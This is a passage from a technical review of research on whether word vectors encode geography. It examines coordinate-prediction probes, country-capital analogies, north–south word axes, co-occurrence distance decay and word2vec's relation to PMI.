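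They aimed to compare methods of making word vectors by checking them against facts about the world instead of human ratings of word similarity. Their only task was predicting the positions of cities. They did not test borders, and they used distances only to measure how far each prediction was from the city's actual position.

They started with 640 cities from a world-clock website and removed names that had more than one word, were missing from the vectors, were ambiguous or had inconsistent accents, which left 440. They trained on 124 of these, chosen by hand to be frequently mentioned and evenly spread over the globe, and tested on the other 316. The table gives results for some of the sets of vectors, all with 300 numbers per word. The last column shows how many of a city's ten nearest neighbours on the real globe were also among its ten nearest in the predictions.

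| Vectors | Words of training text | Mean error (km) | Median error (km) | Nearest ten recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSA | 1–5 billion | 1,437 | 1,159 | 42% |
| fastText | 1–5 billion | 1,686 | 1,429 | 34% |
| Compressed table of PMI values | 2.5 billion | 1,869 | 1,487 | 33% |
| word2vec, five-word window | 1–5 billion | 1,985 | 1,642 | 27% |
| GloVe | 840 billion | 2,044 | 1,681 | 26% |
| word2vec, two-word window | 1–5 billion | 2,279 | 1,762 | 28% |
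| GloVe | 6 billion | 2,604 | 2,116 | 22% |
| word2vec, grammatically linked words only | 1–5 billion | 3,240 | 2,464 | 18% |
| Random numbers | – | 10,040 | 10,422 | 3% |

All of the real vectors predict coordinates far better than random ones do, but the best mean error, 1,437 km, is slightly more than the distance from Paris to Warsaw. For most sets of vectors, the predicted positions of about 90% of the cities were within 2,500 km of the true ones. Konkol and colleagues call an error of that size reasonable, but it is the distance from Paris to Moscow.

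By a rough calculation, 124 training cities spread evenly over the world's inhabited land would leave a typical place about 500 km from the nearest one. Someone who knew only which training city was nearest, and guessed that city's location, would probably have a smaller error than every set of vectors in the table. The vectors usually put a city in the right part of the world but are much less reliable about its location within that region.

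LSA ranked first although it is more than 20 years older than word2vec. It counts words that occur in the same document, and wide contexts seem to help with geography. The word2vec results fit this, since a five-word window did better than a two-word window, and both did better than a version restricted to grammatically linked words. Konkol and colleagues did not train every method on the same text, so differences between the corpora may explain part of the ranking. More text helped GloVe only modestly, even though the largest corpus was 140 times the size of the smallest.

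The largest errors were for cities whose names also refer to something more famous. The vector for *Kobe* reflects the basketball player Kobe Bryant as well as the Japanese port, *Bismarck* mostly means the German chancellor, and *Montgomery* is a common personal name. Konkol and colleagues found no clear relation between how often a city's name appeared in Wikipedia and the size of its error. Louwerse and Zwaan, in contrast, found that frequently mentioned cities were easier to place. The results differ perhaps because billions of words of text mention nearly every city on a world-clock list often enough.

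### Why Paris and France do not make a map

The best-known geographic result from word vectors doesn't involve coordinates. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, the first word2vec paper, tested vectors with analogies such as "Athens is to Greece as Oslo is to what?" Their program computes

Greece − Athens + Oslo

entry by entry, then finds the word whose vector has the highest cosine with the result, leaving out the three words in the question. The answer counts only if it is exactly *Norway*.

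Their test set has 8,869 questions about meaning, as opposed to grammar. More than half ask for the country of a capital city, and another 2,467 ask for the state of an American city. These and the questions on currencies make up 94% of the 8,869. The skip-gram version of word2vec answered 55% of the questions about meaning correctly, compared with 23% and 9% for two older types of neural network trained on the same 320 million words.

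In *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) plotted the vectors of countries and their capitals in two dimensions. The countries lie on one side and the capitals on the other, and the lines joining each country to its capital are roughly parallel. They pointed out that they had not told the program what a capital city is.

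The drawing looks a little like a map, but the position of a country in it can have nothing to do with its position on the globe. Suppose that every capital's vector equals its country's vector plus the same list of numbers c, so that Paris = France + c and Berlin = Germany + c. Then

Berlin − Germany + France = France + c = Paris

and this holds wherever the vectors for France and Germany are. You could exchange France and Paris with Japan and Tokyo, and every analogy would still come out right. A perfect score is therefore compatible with any arrangement of the countries. The analogies test whether the step from country to capital is the same everywhere, which is a relation between two words, whereas a coordinate describes one place relative to all the others.

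The scores are weaker evidence than they appear to be, even about relations. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, showed that the arithmetic amounts to combining three similarities. For *Germany is to Berlin as France is to what*, it selects a word similar to *Berlin* and *France* but dissimilar to *Germany*. *Paris* may score highest largely because it is one of the words closest to *France*.

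In *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, Linzen (2016) allowed the program to answer with words from the question, and the closest word to the result was the question's own third word 93% of the time. He also reversed the questions, which should make no difference if the step from one word to the other is the same for every pair. Accuracy for well-known capitals fell from 90% when the answer was the country to 53% when it was the capital. For American cities and states it fell from 69% to 17%, probably because many cities share one state, so no single step can lead from all of them to it.

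Wider contexts also helped in Linzen's tests, where accuracy on American cities rose from 42% with a window of two words on either side to 68% with ten.

### Borders and membership

None of these experiments trained a regression to predict which countries share a border, and similarity between word vectors is a poor guide to borders on its own. Swansea University's *word2vec revolutionises geography* quotes the word2vec documentation's list of the words closest to *france*, which ranks the Netherlands above Italy, Switzerland and Luxembourg, although those three border France in Europe and the Netherlands does not. It also points out that Russia ranks above Germany, another neighbour of France.

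The larger region that contains a place is much easier to predict. In the 2015 experiment, the regression identified a test country's continent with 98% accuracy, compared with 84% for the baseline. It was equally accurate at predicting which larger regions, such as Western Europe, contain the country.

Gupta, Boleda and Padó (2017), in *Distributed Prediction of Relations for Entities*, trained models to predict the related place itself. Given the vector for Nepal and the relation "capital", a model had to predict a vector close to Kathmandu's. They scored each prediction by the reciprocal of the correct answer's rank, so first place scores 1 and second place 1/2. Their neural network averaged 0.77 on continents and 0.01 on disputed territories. It gave Dhaka as the capital of Nepal, Riyadh for Qatar and Quito for Venezuela, all capitals of other countries in the same region.

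They found that relations with many correct answers are especially hard, because a model trained on all the answers tends to predict a vector somewhere between them. Borders are such a relation (Germany has nine neighbours), so this method would probably predict them badly. A model that takes two countries and predicts whether they share a border might do better. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) tested early transformers on country-level questions and found word2vec a strong competitor to them on coordinates.

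### Neighbours in the training data

The correlation of 0.88 for distances between cities is the most impressive result in these studies, but the test design probably inflates it. Gupta and colleagues split places into training and test sets individually rather than by country, so most test cities in large countries would have had other cities from the same country in the training data.

Gurnee and Tegmark's point about country signals implies that a regression could place a test city near others in its country by recognising only the country. It would put Lille and Nice in the same spot, but most pairs of cities in a worldwide list are in different countries, and for those pairs the distance between the two countries' centres is usually close enough to the true distance to give a high correlation.

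Konkol and colleagues' design leaves less room for this, because 124 training cities cannot include several from most countries. That may partly explain why their errors look so large. Their training cities still cover every region, so the test never requires a prediction for a part of the world with no known cities. A test that left a whole continent out of the training data would require such predictions.

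The choice of places also favours the vectors. Gupta and colleagues needed cities with both a Freebase entry and a vector trained on news, and Konkol and colleagues removed ambiguous and multi-word names, which are often the hardest to place. With only 52 test countries, a few misplaced islands can noticeably affect the results, and the world has too few countries for a larger sample.

None of these studies compared its regression with the country-mean predictor. Barenholtz later did so for several sets of word vectors and found that they ordered places within a country far less accurately than their worldwide R² suggested.

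## Can north, south, east and west be found without training on real coordinates?

Neither of the methods described so far can determine which direction is north on its own. Multidimensional scaling produces a map with an arbitrary orientation, as Louwerse and Zwaan acknowledged, and a regression learns direction from the true coordinates of its training places. A third method compares the vector of a place name with the vectors of the words for north, south, east and west, and needs real coordinates only to check the result.

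### An axis made from two words

Gatti, Marelli and colleagues (2022), in *Spatial Representations Without Spatial Computations*, defined two quantities for each city k:

linguistic latitude = cos(k, North) − cos(k, South)

linguistic longitude = cos(k, East) − cos(k, West)

In an invented example, Oslo has a cosine of 0.35 with *North* and 0.29 with *South*, and Athens has 0.31 and 0.33. Subtracting the *South* cosine from the *North* cosine gives linguistic latitudes of 0.06 for Oslo and −0.02 for Athens, so the method puts Oslo north of Athens.

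The subtraction matters because a cosine reflects much more than location. In *Decomposing geographical judgments into spatial, temporal and linguistic components*, Gatti, Anceresi and colleagues (2024) give the example of Milan. Its Italian vector has a cosine of 0.638 with Rome and 0.633 with Bergamo, although Rome is nearly 500 km away and Bergamo about 50 km. They suggest that people write about Milan and Rome in similar ways because both are big cities. If being a big city raises a name's cosines with *North* and *South* equally, subtracting one cosine from the other removes the effect.

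The formula turns out to be a linear probe. If every vector is first scaled to length 1, then

cos(k, North) − cos(k, South) = k · (North − South)

which is a weighted sum of the city's 300 numbers. Here the weights come from the vectors of two words instead of from known latitudes. There is no fitting, so there is no risk of overfitting. But the method also can't learn to ignore the parts of *North* and *South* that have nothing to do with latitude. Its results are not in degrees either, and a linguistic latitude of zero has no connection with the equator.

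Researchers had already used axes of this kind for other purposes. In *The Geometry of Culture*, Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2018) built them from pairs of words such as *rich* and *poor*, and found that words' positions along them matched associations people reported in surveys.

### Twenty-five capitals in eight languages

Gatti and colleagues tested their formula on 25 European capitals, using fastText vectors for English, German, Italian, Spanish, Portuguese, French, Dutch and Norwegian. Each language has its own vectors and its own direction words, so every capital had eight linguistic latitudes and eight linguistic longitudes.

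They then fitted a linear mixed model, a regression that gives each city and each language its own baseline. Linguistic latitude rose by 0.002 for every degree further north, and linguistic longitude by 0.001 for every degree further east. Both trends are statistically significant but small. Madrid and Helsinki, which are 20 degrees of latitude apart, would differ by about 0.04 in linguistic latitude.

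True latitude accounted for 24% of the variance in linguistic latitude, and true longitude for 10% of the variance in linguistic longitude. Gatti and colleagues write that text alone gives real positions "with high confidence". This is fair if it means the trend is very unlikely to be chance, but it doesn't mean the positions are accurate. They also say the map is distorted, because so much of the variance is unexplained.

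The percentages probably understate how much the vectors contain, though, because they count all differences between languages as unexplained. If each capital has a value in all eight languages, the significance tests are equivalent to tests on each capital's average across the languages. Working backwards from them then gives correlations of about 0.78 for latitude and 0.66 for longitude, or roughly 60% and 43% of the variance. Averaging cancels errors specific to one language, but not errors that all eight share.

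### Italian cities and response times

Gatti and colleagues also tested whether the distortions in these text-based maps resemble those in people's mental maps. They showed 43 Italian students the names of two Italian cities at a time and asked them to pick the more northerly one as quickly as possible. The 110 pairs came from 11 cities between Milan and Palermo. They then compared how well the two cities' difference in true latitude and their difference in linguistic latitude predicted the students' performance.

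True latitude predicted whether the students were right better than linguistic latitude did, explaining 29% of the variance against 23%. Each extra degree between the cities roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer. Linguistic latitude better predicted how quickly they gave correct answers, but it explained only 7% of the variance, against 5% for true latitude.

In the third experiment, 41 students saw a red dot on a blank map of Italy and chose which of two named cities it marked. True coordinates again predicted accuracy better. Text-based coordinates predicted response times better by 2.2 points on the Akaike information criterion, a measure of how well a model fits, and Gatti and colleagues treat a gap above 2 as significant. However, the true coordinates explained 2% of the variance in response times and the text-based ones 1%. Text-based longitude had no detectable effect on either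 accuracy or speed.

The experiments with students are not evidence that the method finds north, because the predictor was the absolute difference between two cities. If linguistic latitude had been reversed, with Palermo at the top of Italy and Milan at the bottom, every pair's score would have been unchanged. The true and text-based differences were also too closely related to include in one model, so these experiments could not test whether the text-based ones added anything. In 2024, Gatti and colleagues combined true and cosine-based distance to analyze a task in which 58 students judged which of two cities was closer to Milan. True distance mattered most, but cosine-based distance still helped explain performance.

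### What Gatti and colleagues conclude

Neuroscientists have found cells in and around the hippocampus, a part of the brain, that respond to an animal's position, and many think that mental maps depend on this specialised system. Gatti and colleagues argue that a map does not strictly need one. They describe the way word vectors are learned as mathematically equivalent to the Rescorla–Wagner model of 1972, a standard account of how animals learn associations, yet the vectors still produce a map with directions. Gatti and colleagues don't claim that people learn geography only from language. Since true coordinates predicted accuracy better, they conclude that spatial and linguistic learning probably interact.

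Learning the vectors involves no spatial computation, but turning them into a map does. In the capitals experiment, a researcher who already knew that north is the opposite of south, and that east and west lie at right angles to them, chose the four words and plotted the results on two perpendicular axes. The vectors supplied only the cities' positions along each axis. The experiment therefore shows that text contains enough information for someone who understands the directions to orient a map. This is a narrower result than showing that associative learning alone produces a map, and researchers disagree about whether information of this kind counts as a map.

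### Underground stations in five cities

Anceresi, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *A map of words*, tried the same approach inside cities. They took fastText vectors in the local language for the names of 1,083 underground stations (175 in Berlin, 265 in London, 241 in Madrid, 107 in Milan and 295 in Paris). They expected this to be harder because people write less about neighbourhoods than about capitals, and because many station names, such as *Angel* in London, have other meanings.

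Multi-word names cause another problem. Here, fastText treats a name like *Elephant & Castle* as one long string of five-character fragments, so the name's vector can depend on its spelling as well as on what people write about the place. Neighbouring stations often have similarly spelled names, such as Clapham North, Clapham Common and Clapham South, which are consecutive stops in London.

The spelling of city names can carry geographic information even when the names share no words. *Language statistics shape spatial processing*, a preprint covering more than 40,000 cities in five European countries, reports that the letters and letter pairs in a city's name are systematically related to its location. When the researchers invented plausible city names and asked people where these cities were, the answers followed the same regularities. Because fastText uses spelling and word2vec does not,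 a relation between vectors and location is weaker evidence about co-occurrence in fastText than in word2vec.

Anceresi and colleagues first tested whether 1 minus the cosine between the vectors of two station names predicted the distance between the stations, using every pair of stations in the same city. It did in four of the five cities, with coefficients of 0.042 in Milan, 0.027 in London, 0.024 in Berlin and 0.015 in Paris. The coefficient for Madrid, 0.005, was not significant (p = 0.10).

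These effects are hard to interpret. The paper gives distances in kilometres, but a coefficient of 0.027 would then mean that two London stations with a cosine of 0 are only 27 metres further apart than two with a cosine of 1. The unit is more likely to be degrees, which would make the difference about 3 km. Also, with about 128,000 pairs in total, even a very weak relation can be statistically significant.

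Anceresi and colleagues suggest that ambiguous and multi-word names may explain why the cities differ. Madrid does have stations called Sevilla and Colombia, but Paris has stations called Rome and Stalingrad, and its result was significant. Madrid also has more than twice as many stations as Milan, where the coefficient was largest, so a shortage of data is not a good explanation. The Madrid estimate is positive and its margin of error runs from about zero to 0.011, so the relation could be weak or absent. The signal within cities seems faint enough for differences in how cities name their stations to obscure it.

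The second experiment applied the direction words to the same stations. Linguistic latitude was related to true latitude (p = 0.006), and linguistic longitude was barely related to true longitude (p = 0.048). Neither relation differed significantly between cities. Anceresi and colleagues conclude that the vectors encode the stations' coordinates, but the test statistics imply that the direction words account for less than 1% of the variance:

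| Places | Latitude, variance explained | Longitude, variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| 25 capitals, separate languages | 24% | 10% |
| 25 capitals, averaged over eight languages (calculated from the tests) | about 60% | about 43% |
| 1,083 underground stations (calculated from the tests) | about 0.7% | about 0.4% |

These estimates are too weak to locate a station. Anceresi and colleagues acknowledge that their results are less accurate than those for larger areas. Some station names also contain a direction word that describes the station's position relative to a district, not the whole city. West Ham, for example, is in east London.

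The last experiment tested whether text reflects the real positions of London's stations or their positions on the official Underground map, which simplifies the routes into straight lines. An earlier study had measured the links between stations on the map and found a correlation of only 0.22 with the real distances. Anceresi and colleagues compared all pairs of stations and found that the map closely matched the real positions, with a standardised coefficient of 0.89 for distances and correlations of 0.95 for both coordinates. They attributed the disagreement to different map versions and ways of measuring. Another likely reason is that a map can distort the distances between neighbouring stations and still keep the overall layout.

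Distances between the names' vectors were related about equally to both maps. Anceresi and colleagues note that this may be because the maps are so similar. The comparison therefore cannot show whether the vectors reflect the real city or the map of it that passengers see every day.

### What direction words pick up besides direction

Some occurrences of *North* and *South* in text come from proper names such as North Dakota, South Africa and North Korea. Gatti and colleagues probably made this problem worse by using the capitalised forms in their main analysis, although they also report a version with lower-case words. The direction in a region's name is relative to something nearby. For example, Seoul, in South Korea, is further north than Algiers, in North Africa. Within Europe or Italy, relative directions mostly match directions on the globe, so these are favourable places to test the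 method.

Climate and wealth are also possible explanations. *Semantic projection* (2018) used the opposite-words technique to measure temperature and wealth. Its temperature axis had *hot*, *warm* and *tropical* at one end and *cold*, *cool* and *frigid* at the other, and its wealth axis used words such as *rich* and *poor*. Northern European capitals tend to be colder and richer than southern ones, and northern Italy is richer than the south. If *North* appears in colder or richer contexts than *South*, the formula could rank these cities fairly well without detecting direction. Gatti and colleagues also used only one word for each end of an axis, while *Semantic projection* used three, which reduces the influence of any one word's other meanings.

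The east–west axis has a similar problem because *East* and *West* were political terms in Europe for decades. Most capitals of former communist countries are in the east of the continent, so a vector that reflected only Cold War alliances would still correlate with longitude. Helsinki and Athens would help to distinguish longitude from politics, since both are further east than Warsaw and Budapest but neither was in the communist bloc.

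Words with no directional meaning can also track coordinates. For each of 15,923 common words, Barenholtz measured its similarity to 33,500 place names around the world and correlated those similarities with the places' latitude and longitude. Names of eastern places were closer to British spellings such as *organising* and *centred*, and western ones to *ucla* and *purdue*, which are American universities. Southern places were closer to *dengue* and *madagascar*, and northern ones to words such as *theorem* and *xerox*, which he did not try to interpret. The correlations reached 0.45.

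Gatti and colleagues report that *North* and *South* explain 24% of the variance in latitude among European capitals, a correlation of about 0.49. Barenholtz's best words did about as well on places worldwide. The comparison is loose, because the places differ and Barenholtz selected the strongest correlations from thousands of words, while Gatti and colleagues chose theirs in advance. Still, it means that a correlation of this size is not enough to show that the directional meaning of *North* is responsible.

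A stricter test would compare the direction axis with axes for temperature and wealth on the same cities, and include places where the usual associations reverse. Northern Australia is warmer than the south, and northern Brazil is poorer than the south. If *North* minus *South* still ranked Darwin as more northern than Melbourne and Recife as more northern than Porto Alegre, climate and wealth would be much less plausible explanations.

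## What in ordinary text carries the geographic signal?

Two city names can get similar vectors from text in two ways. Writers may mention the cities together, as they do with *Memphis* and *Nashville* in articles about Tennessee. Or the names may appear near the same words. *Lyon* and *Grenoble* could get similar vectors even if no passage contained both, because people write about each of them with words such as *French*, *Alps* and *euros*.

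The kind of geography the vectors contain depends on which of these matters more. If writers name two cities together more often the closer they are, the counts contain information about distance itself. Shared words, such as the name of a language, currency or state, mostly show which region a city belongs to.

### Artificial text about invented cities

Avery, Goldstone and Jones, in *Reconstructing Maps from Text* (2020), tested the role of direct co-occurrence by generating their own text. They placed 20 cities, called A to T, on three invented maps, scattered at random, in clusters or in a circle. For every pair of cities, a program wrote short statements such as "A near_to B", using *near* if the distance was below the map's average and *far* otherwise. A second set of statements used compass directions, as in "A north_of B" and "B south_of A".

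Each map and type of statement gave 380 different statements, from which they built corpora of 10,000. In half of the corpora every statement appeared equally often, about 26 times. In the other half, statements about close pairs appeared more often than statements about distant ones. (The formula printed in the paper favours distant pairs, but the results make sense only if the description in words is the correct one.)

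They then trained four standard methods on each corpus: LSA, GloVe, CBOW (a version of word2vec), and a matrix of PMI values with negative values set to zero. Like Louwerse and Zwaan, they used MDS to draw a map from the similarities and bidimensional regression to compare it with the original. The table gives the range of r over the three maps and two types of statement. The last row is for a different kind of model, described below.

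| Method | Every pair mentioned equally often | Close pairs mentioned more often |
|---|---|---|
| LSA | 0.20–0.41 | 0.09–0.87 |
| CBOW | 0.11–0.77 | 0.67–0.99 |
| GloVe | 0.06–0.77 | 0.88–1.00 |
| PMI table | 0.11–0.47 | 0.96–1.00 |
| Instance model | 0.83–1.00 | 0.84–1.00 |

When every pair appeared equally often, the standard methods mostly failed. The scores come from the affine form of the regression, which would typically give even 20 randomly scattered points an r of about 0.3. The scores in the first column are around that level, except for two of 0.77, for CBOW and GloVe on the clustered map with compass directions. Even there, GloVe's drawing did not separate the clusters well.

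When pairs of nearby cities appeared more often, the maps were usually good and sometimes perfect. The PMI table did best, although it does not compress anything into vectors. The one clear failure was LSA on the circular map with *near* and *far* (r = 0.09). Avery and colleagues concluded in the 2021 journal version that standard methods can reproduce a map only if direct co-occurrences between city names reflect the distances between the cities.

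The failures follow from how the statements were built. If every pair of cities appears equally often, A co-occurs equally often with every other city, so these counts contain no information about distance. The only other words are *near* and *far*, and how often A occurs with each depends only on how many cities are near it, not on which ones. Compass directions help little, because a method that ignores word order sees A and B equally often with *north_of* and *south_of* in "A north_of B" and "B south_of A", and cannot tell which city is further north.

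The artificial corpora also limit what the experiment can show about newspapers or Wikipedia. The invented cities have no languages, rivers, governors or weather, so neighbouring cities can share almost nothing except each other's names. Avery and colleagues showed that standard methods need direct co-occurrence when there is nothing else to learn from, but ordinary text usually contains other information to learn from.

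### A model that stores every statement

The fifth method in the table, the instance theory of semantics, stores every statement as a separate memory instead of computing a fixed vector for each word. It works out a word's meaning only on request, by adding up the memories that contain the word. If the request contains two words, it adds up only the memories that contain both.

Avery and colleagues adapted this to compare two cities, a and b, through every other word i in the corpus:

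similarity(a, b) = Σᵢ cosine( context(a, i), context(b, i) )

Here context(a, i) is what remains of the memories containing both a and i after removing a and i. In these short statements, this is only the word for the relation between a and i.

Suppose cities A and B are close together, C and D are close together, and the two pairs are far apart. The model compares A with B using the other two cities, C and D. A and B are both far from C, so their contexts match and the cosine is 1. The same is true for D, so the total is 2. The model compares A with C using B and D. A is near B but C is far from B, so the contexts differ and the cosine is about 0. D gives the same result, so the total is about 0. The model therefore puts A close to B and far from C, although every pair of names appeared equally often.

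Its lowest r in any condition was 0.83. The equally sampled corpora therefore contained the information, and the standard methods lost it when they merged all the contexts of a word. However, these corpora contain explicit statements of the spatial relation between every pair of cities, about 50 for each pair. Ordinary text rarely contains statements that one city is far from another, so the result shows what a method could do with such statements, not where the geography in newspaper vectors comes from.

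### How quickly co-occurrence falls with distance

Standard methods would get a usable signal from names alone if people really do mention nearby places together more often. Tobler proposed in 1970 that "near things are more related than distant things", an idea now known as the first law of geography. Researchers have tested it on text by fitting the gravity model, with the exponent β left free instead of fixed at 2 as Tobler and Wineburg had assumed. In terms of PMI, this gives

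PMI = constant − β log₂ d

so β is the number of points of PMI lost each time the distance d doubles.

*Analyzing relatedness by toponym co-occurrences on web pages* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2014) used a search engine to count how often the names of Chinese provinces occur in the same document, and found a distance-decay exponent of only 0.2. *Extracting and Analyzing Semantic Relatedness between Cities Using News Articles* (Hu, Ye and Shaw, 2017) found almost the same value, 0.23, using ten years of articles from *The Guardian* and the 100 largest cities in the contiguous United States. *Using toponym co-occurrences to measure relationships between places* (Meijers and Peris, 2018) counted the names of 1,639 Dutch places in roughly 25 million web pages, and measured the size of each place by its population instead of its number of mentions.

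Hecht and Moxley (2009), in *Terabytes of Tobler*, counted links between Wikipedia articles about places in 22 languages, rather than place names. Articles about places less than 50 km apart were about 245 times as likely to be linked as two random articles, but this advantage disappeared by about 650 km.

| Source | What was counted | Exponent | Change when distance doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Chinese provinces on web pages | 0.20 | −13% |
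| Hu and colleagues | 100 American cities in *The Guardian* | 0.23 | −15% |
| Meijers and Peris | 100 largest Dutch places on web pages | 0.38 | −23% |
| Meijers and Peris | Dutch places, including smaller ones | 0.52 | −30% |
| Hecht and Moxley | Wikipedia links, average of 22 languages | 1.62 | −67% |
| Tobler and Wineburg | Assumed for Assyrian tablets | 2.00 | −75% |

All the measured exponents have the expected sign, but they were measured in ways too different to average. Hecht and Moxley fitted theirs only up to 1,000 km and included pairs with no link. Hu and colleagues left out the 1,105 pairs of cities, out of 4,950, that never appeared in the same article. If distant pairs are the most likely never to appear together, leaving out such pairs makes the decline with distance look gentler than it is. Wikipedia editors also add links deliberately, while a news article can mention two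 cities for reasons unrelated to either.

With an exponent of 0.23, a city 100 km away would co-occur with a given city only about 2.3 times as often as an equally prominent city 4,000 km away. Chance could easily hide such a difference when the counts are small. This may partly explain why Louwerse and Zwaan got only a rough map from a trillion words of web phrases, and why Recchia and Louwerse did much better by using only the known places with the highest PMI.

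### Hurricanes and film stars

The low exponent for news is an average over very different subjects. Hu and colleagues trained a program to sort the articles into 17 topics and fitted the gravity model to each one. Stories about disasters had the steepest decline (0.61), since one hurricane or wildfire tends to affect neighbouring cities, followed by the environment (0.43) and crime (0.37). The exponent was only 0.08 for sport, where teams travel all over the country, and 0.03 for human interest, which is largely about celebrities and awards.

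For several of these topics, including disasters, the model explained less than half of the variance, so the exact exponents are uncertain. The ordering is plausible, though, and suggests that the quality of a map depends on the kind of text as well as the amount. A corpus with a lot of text about local crime and weather should give a better map than one of the same size about film and sport.

### Similarity between places that do not mention each other

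Li, Sen and Hecht (2014), in *Leveraging Advances in Natural Language Processing to Better Understand Tobler's First Law*, came closer to measuring the effect of shared words. They compared Wikipedia articles about places using several measures of relatedness. One compares the words in two articles and another compares the pages linked to or from each, so two places can score highly even if neither article mentions the other.

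They combined the measures and applied them to random pairs of places in 20 language editions. Pairs less than 50 km apart were on average in the 93rd percentile of relatedness, and pairs about 1,000 km apart were in the 70th. Beyond a certain distance, from 850 km in the Czech and Catalan editions to 2,300 km in the Japanese one, closer pairs were no longer consistently more related. Each measure gave the same pattern when used separately.

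Shared vocabulary therefore contains geographic information, mostly about the region a place is in. Barenholtz's finding that words such as *dengue* track latitude supports this. But articles about a city often mention its neighbours too, so these results cannot show whether shared words would be enough if the city names did not occur together. Karkada and colleagues tested the same question for months of the year, by deleting the co-occurrences between month names in ordinary text.

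### Fame and uneven coverage

A city's co-occurrences depend more on how often people mention it than on where it is. Population was about three times as important as distance in predicting co-occurrences among the 100 largest Dutch places. A map drawn from raw counts would pull most cities towards the most famous ones. PMI corrects for this as long as co-occurrences rise in proportion to mentions, but it cannot correct for a newspaper's particular interests. New York dominated all four topic networks that Hu and colleagues plotted, and they suggest that this may be partly because *The Guardian* has its main American office there.

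Wikipedia has similar biases. In the Western European editions, relatedness rises again at distances of around 5,000 km. Li and colleagues attribute this to the large number of articles about Western Europe and the American East Coast, which are about that far apart and have a long shared history. A map based on these editions would probably make the Atlantic too narrow.

### States and capitals

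Governments also connect places in ways that have little to do with distance. The Hague, the seat of the Dutch government, is about 50 km from Amsterdam, while Utrecht is about 35 km away. Meijers and Peris found that Amsterdam and The Hague co-occur 10% more often than the gravity model predicts, and Amsterdam and Utrecht 3% less often. With a distance exponent of 0.38, the extra 15 km should reduce co-occurrences by about 13%, so being the seat of government roughly makes up for the greater distance.

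Being in the same state can matter more than distance. Wikipedia represents each place by a single point, and Li and colleagues note that the point for Texas is 362 km from Dallas. Oklahoma City is only about 300 km from Dallas, but writers have far more reason to mention Dallas with its own state. Li and colleagues removed states and countries from their data to avoid this problem. The text used to train word vectors still contains them, so *Texas* often appears near both *Dallas* and *El Paso* and makes their vectors more similar, although the cities are about 900 km apart.

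Hu and colleagues also describe a 2017 study of news articles in which Zhong and colleagues found that places are more likely to co-occur if they are at the same administrative level, such as two provinces, or if one contains the other. Links like these help a regression identify a city's country or state, but they can exaggerate the distance between neighbouring places on opposite sides of a border.

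### Names that mean something else

Meijers and Peris listed ways that counting place names can go wrong in Dutch. *Hoorn* also means "horn" and *Houten* "made of wood". *Born*, *Made* and *Well* are Dutch places and also English words, which matters because many Dutch websites contain English. *Groningen* and *Utrecht* are both cities and provinces, about 50 names belong to more than one place, and *Vries* is part of a common surname. Other places have two names, such as The Hague, whose count is split between *Den Haag* and *'s-Gravenhage*.

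More than 85% of the Dutch names had none of these problems, but the gravity model still fitted the data substantially better once it accounted for the ambiguous ones. Population and distance explained almost two-thirds of the variation in co-occurrences among the 100 largest places, but only a third among all 1,639, partly because many pairs of small places never co-occur.

The surrounding words can often show which place a writer means. Hu and colleagues describe rules, based on co-occurrences in Wikipedia, that match *Paris* to the city in Texas when *Lamar County* follows it. Applying such rules before training could give the two cities separate vectors. Without that step, the single vector for *Paris* mostly reflects the French city, so a probe will place Paris, Texas, in France.

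## Why does distance on the ground become a direction among word vectors?

Co-occurrence counts describe pairs of places. If *Lyon* appears near *Grenoble* more often than near *Lille*, the counts suggest that Lyon is closer to Grenoble, but they don't give the latitude of any of the three cities. A linear probe can recover latitude only if the vectors have a direction along which places lie roughly in order from south to north, and nothing in the training of word2vec requires one.

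Methods such as word2vec compress a table of PMI values. If those values depend on distance, the strongest patterns in the table are waves that vary gradually across the map.

### What word2vec compresses

Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out why word2vec's dot products approximate PMI. Suppose a pair co-occurs a times in the corpus and the program draws it at random b times. If x is the dot product and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), each co-occurrence pushes x up by an amount proportional to 1 − σ(x), and each random draw pushes it down by an amount proportional to σ(x). The two cancel when

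a × (1 − σ(x)) = b × σ(x), which gives x = ln(a/b)

The program makes k random draws for every real pair, so b is k times the number of co-occurrences expected by chance. Therefore

x = PMI − ln k

This PMI uses natural logarithms, which only changes the scale. In the invented example, Nashville co-occurred with Memphis 20 times as often as chance, and Chicago twice as often as chance. With k = 5, the dot products would settle at ln 4 ≈ 1.4 for Nashville and ln 0.4 ≈ −0.9 for Chicago. Subtracting ln 5 lowers every dot product equally, so the differences between them stay the same.

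(Word2vec in fact learns two vectors for each word, one for when it is at the centre of a window and one for when it is a neighbour. The dot product here is between one of each.)

The result is exact only if the vectors are long enough for the program to set every dot product independently. Levy and Goldberg's vocabulary had 189,533 words, so their table had about 36 billion entries, far more than vectors with a few hundred numbers each can reproduce exactly. Word2vec therefore approximates the table, and its training allows larger errors on rare pairs than on frequent ones.

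Their proof does not settle which compromise it reaches. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, solved this for a close relative of word2vec. They replaced its training objective with a simpler formula that matches it when dot products are near zero, gave every pair of words equal weight and used one vector per word. Training then amounts to choosing vectors w that minimise

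the sum over all pairs of (w_i · w_j − M_ij)²

where

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

Here P_i P_j is how often words i and j would co-occur by chance, and P_ij is how often they actually do. M is close to PMI for moderate associations. A pair that co-occurs twice as often as chance has an M of 0.67 and a PMI of 0.69. For a pair that co-occurs 20 times as often as chance, M is 1.81 and PMI is 3.00. For a pair that never co-occurs, M is −2 and PMI is minus infinity.

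Those infinities matter in practice. On 2 billion words of Wikipedia, vectors made by compressing the raw PMI table answered 8% of the standard analogy questions correctly, because the compression mostly fits the huge negative values of pairs that rarely co-occur. Compressing M directly gave 66%, close to word2vec's 68%, so the simplified model is a good stand-in for word2vec, at least with the 10,000-word vocabulary used here. The 2025 paper did not compare it with GloVe.

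### From a table to directions

The best compression of a table like M can be found from its eigenvectors. Suppose we give every word a number, then replace each word's number with a weighted sum of all the numbers, using the entries in that word's row of the table as weights. This usually changes the numbers' proportions to one another. If it instead multiplies every number by the same factor λ, the list of numbers is an eigenvector and λ is its eigenvalue.

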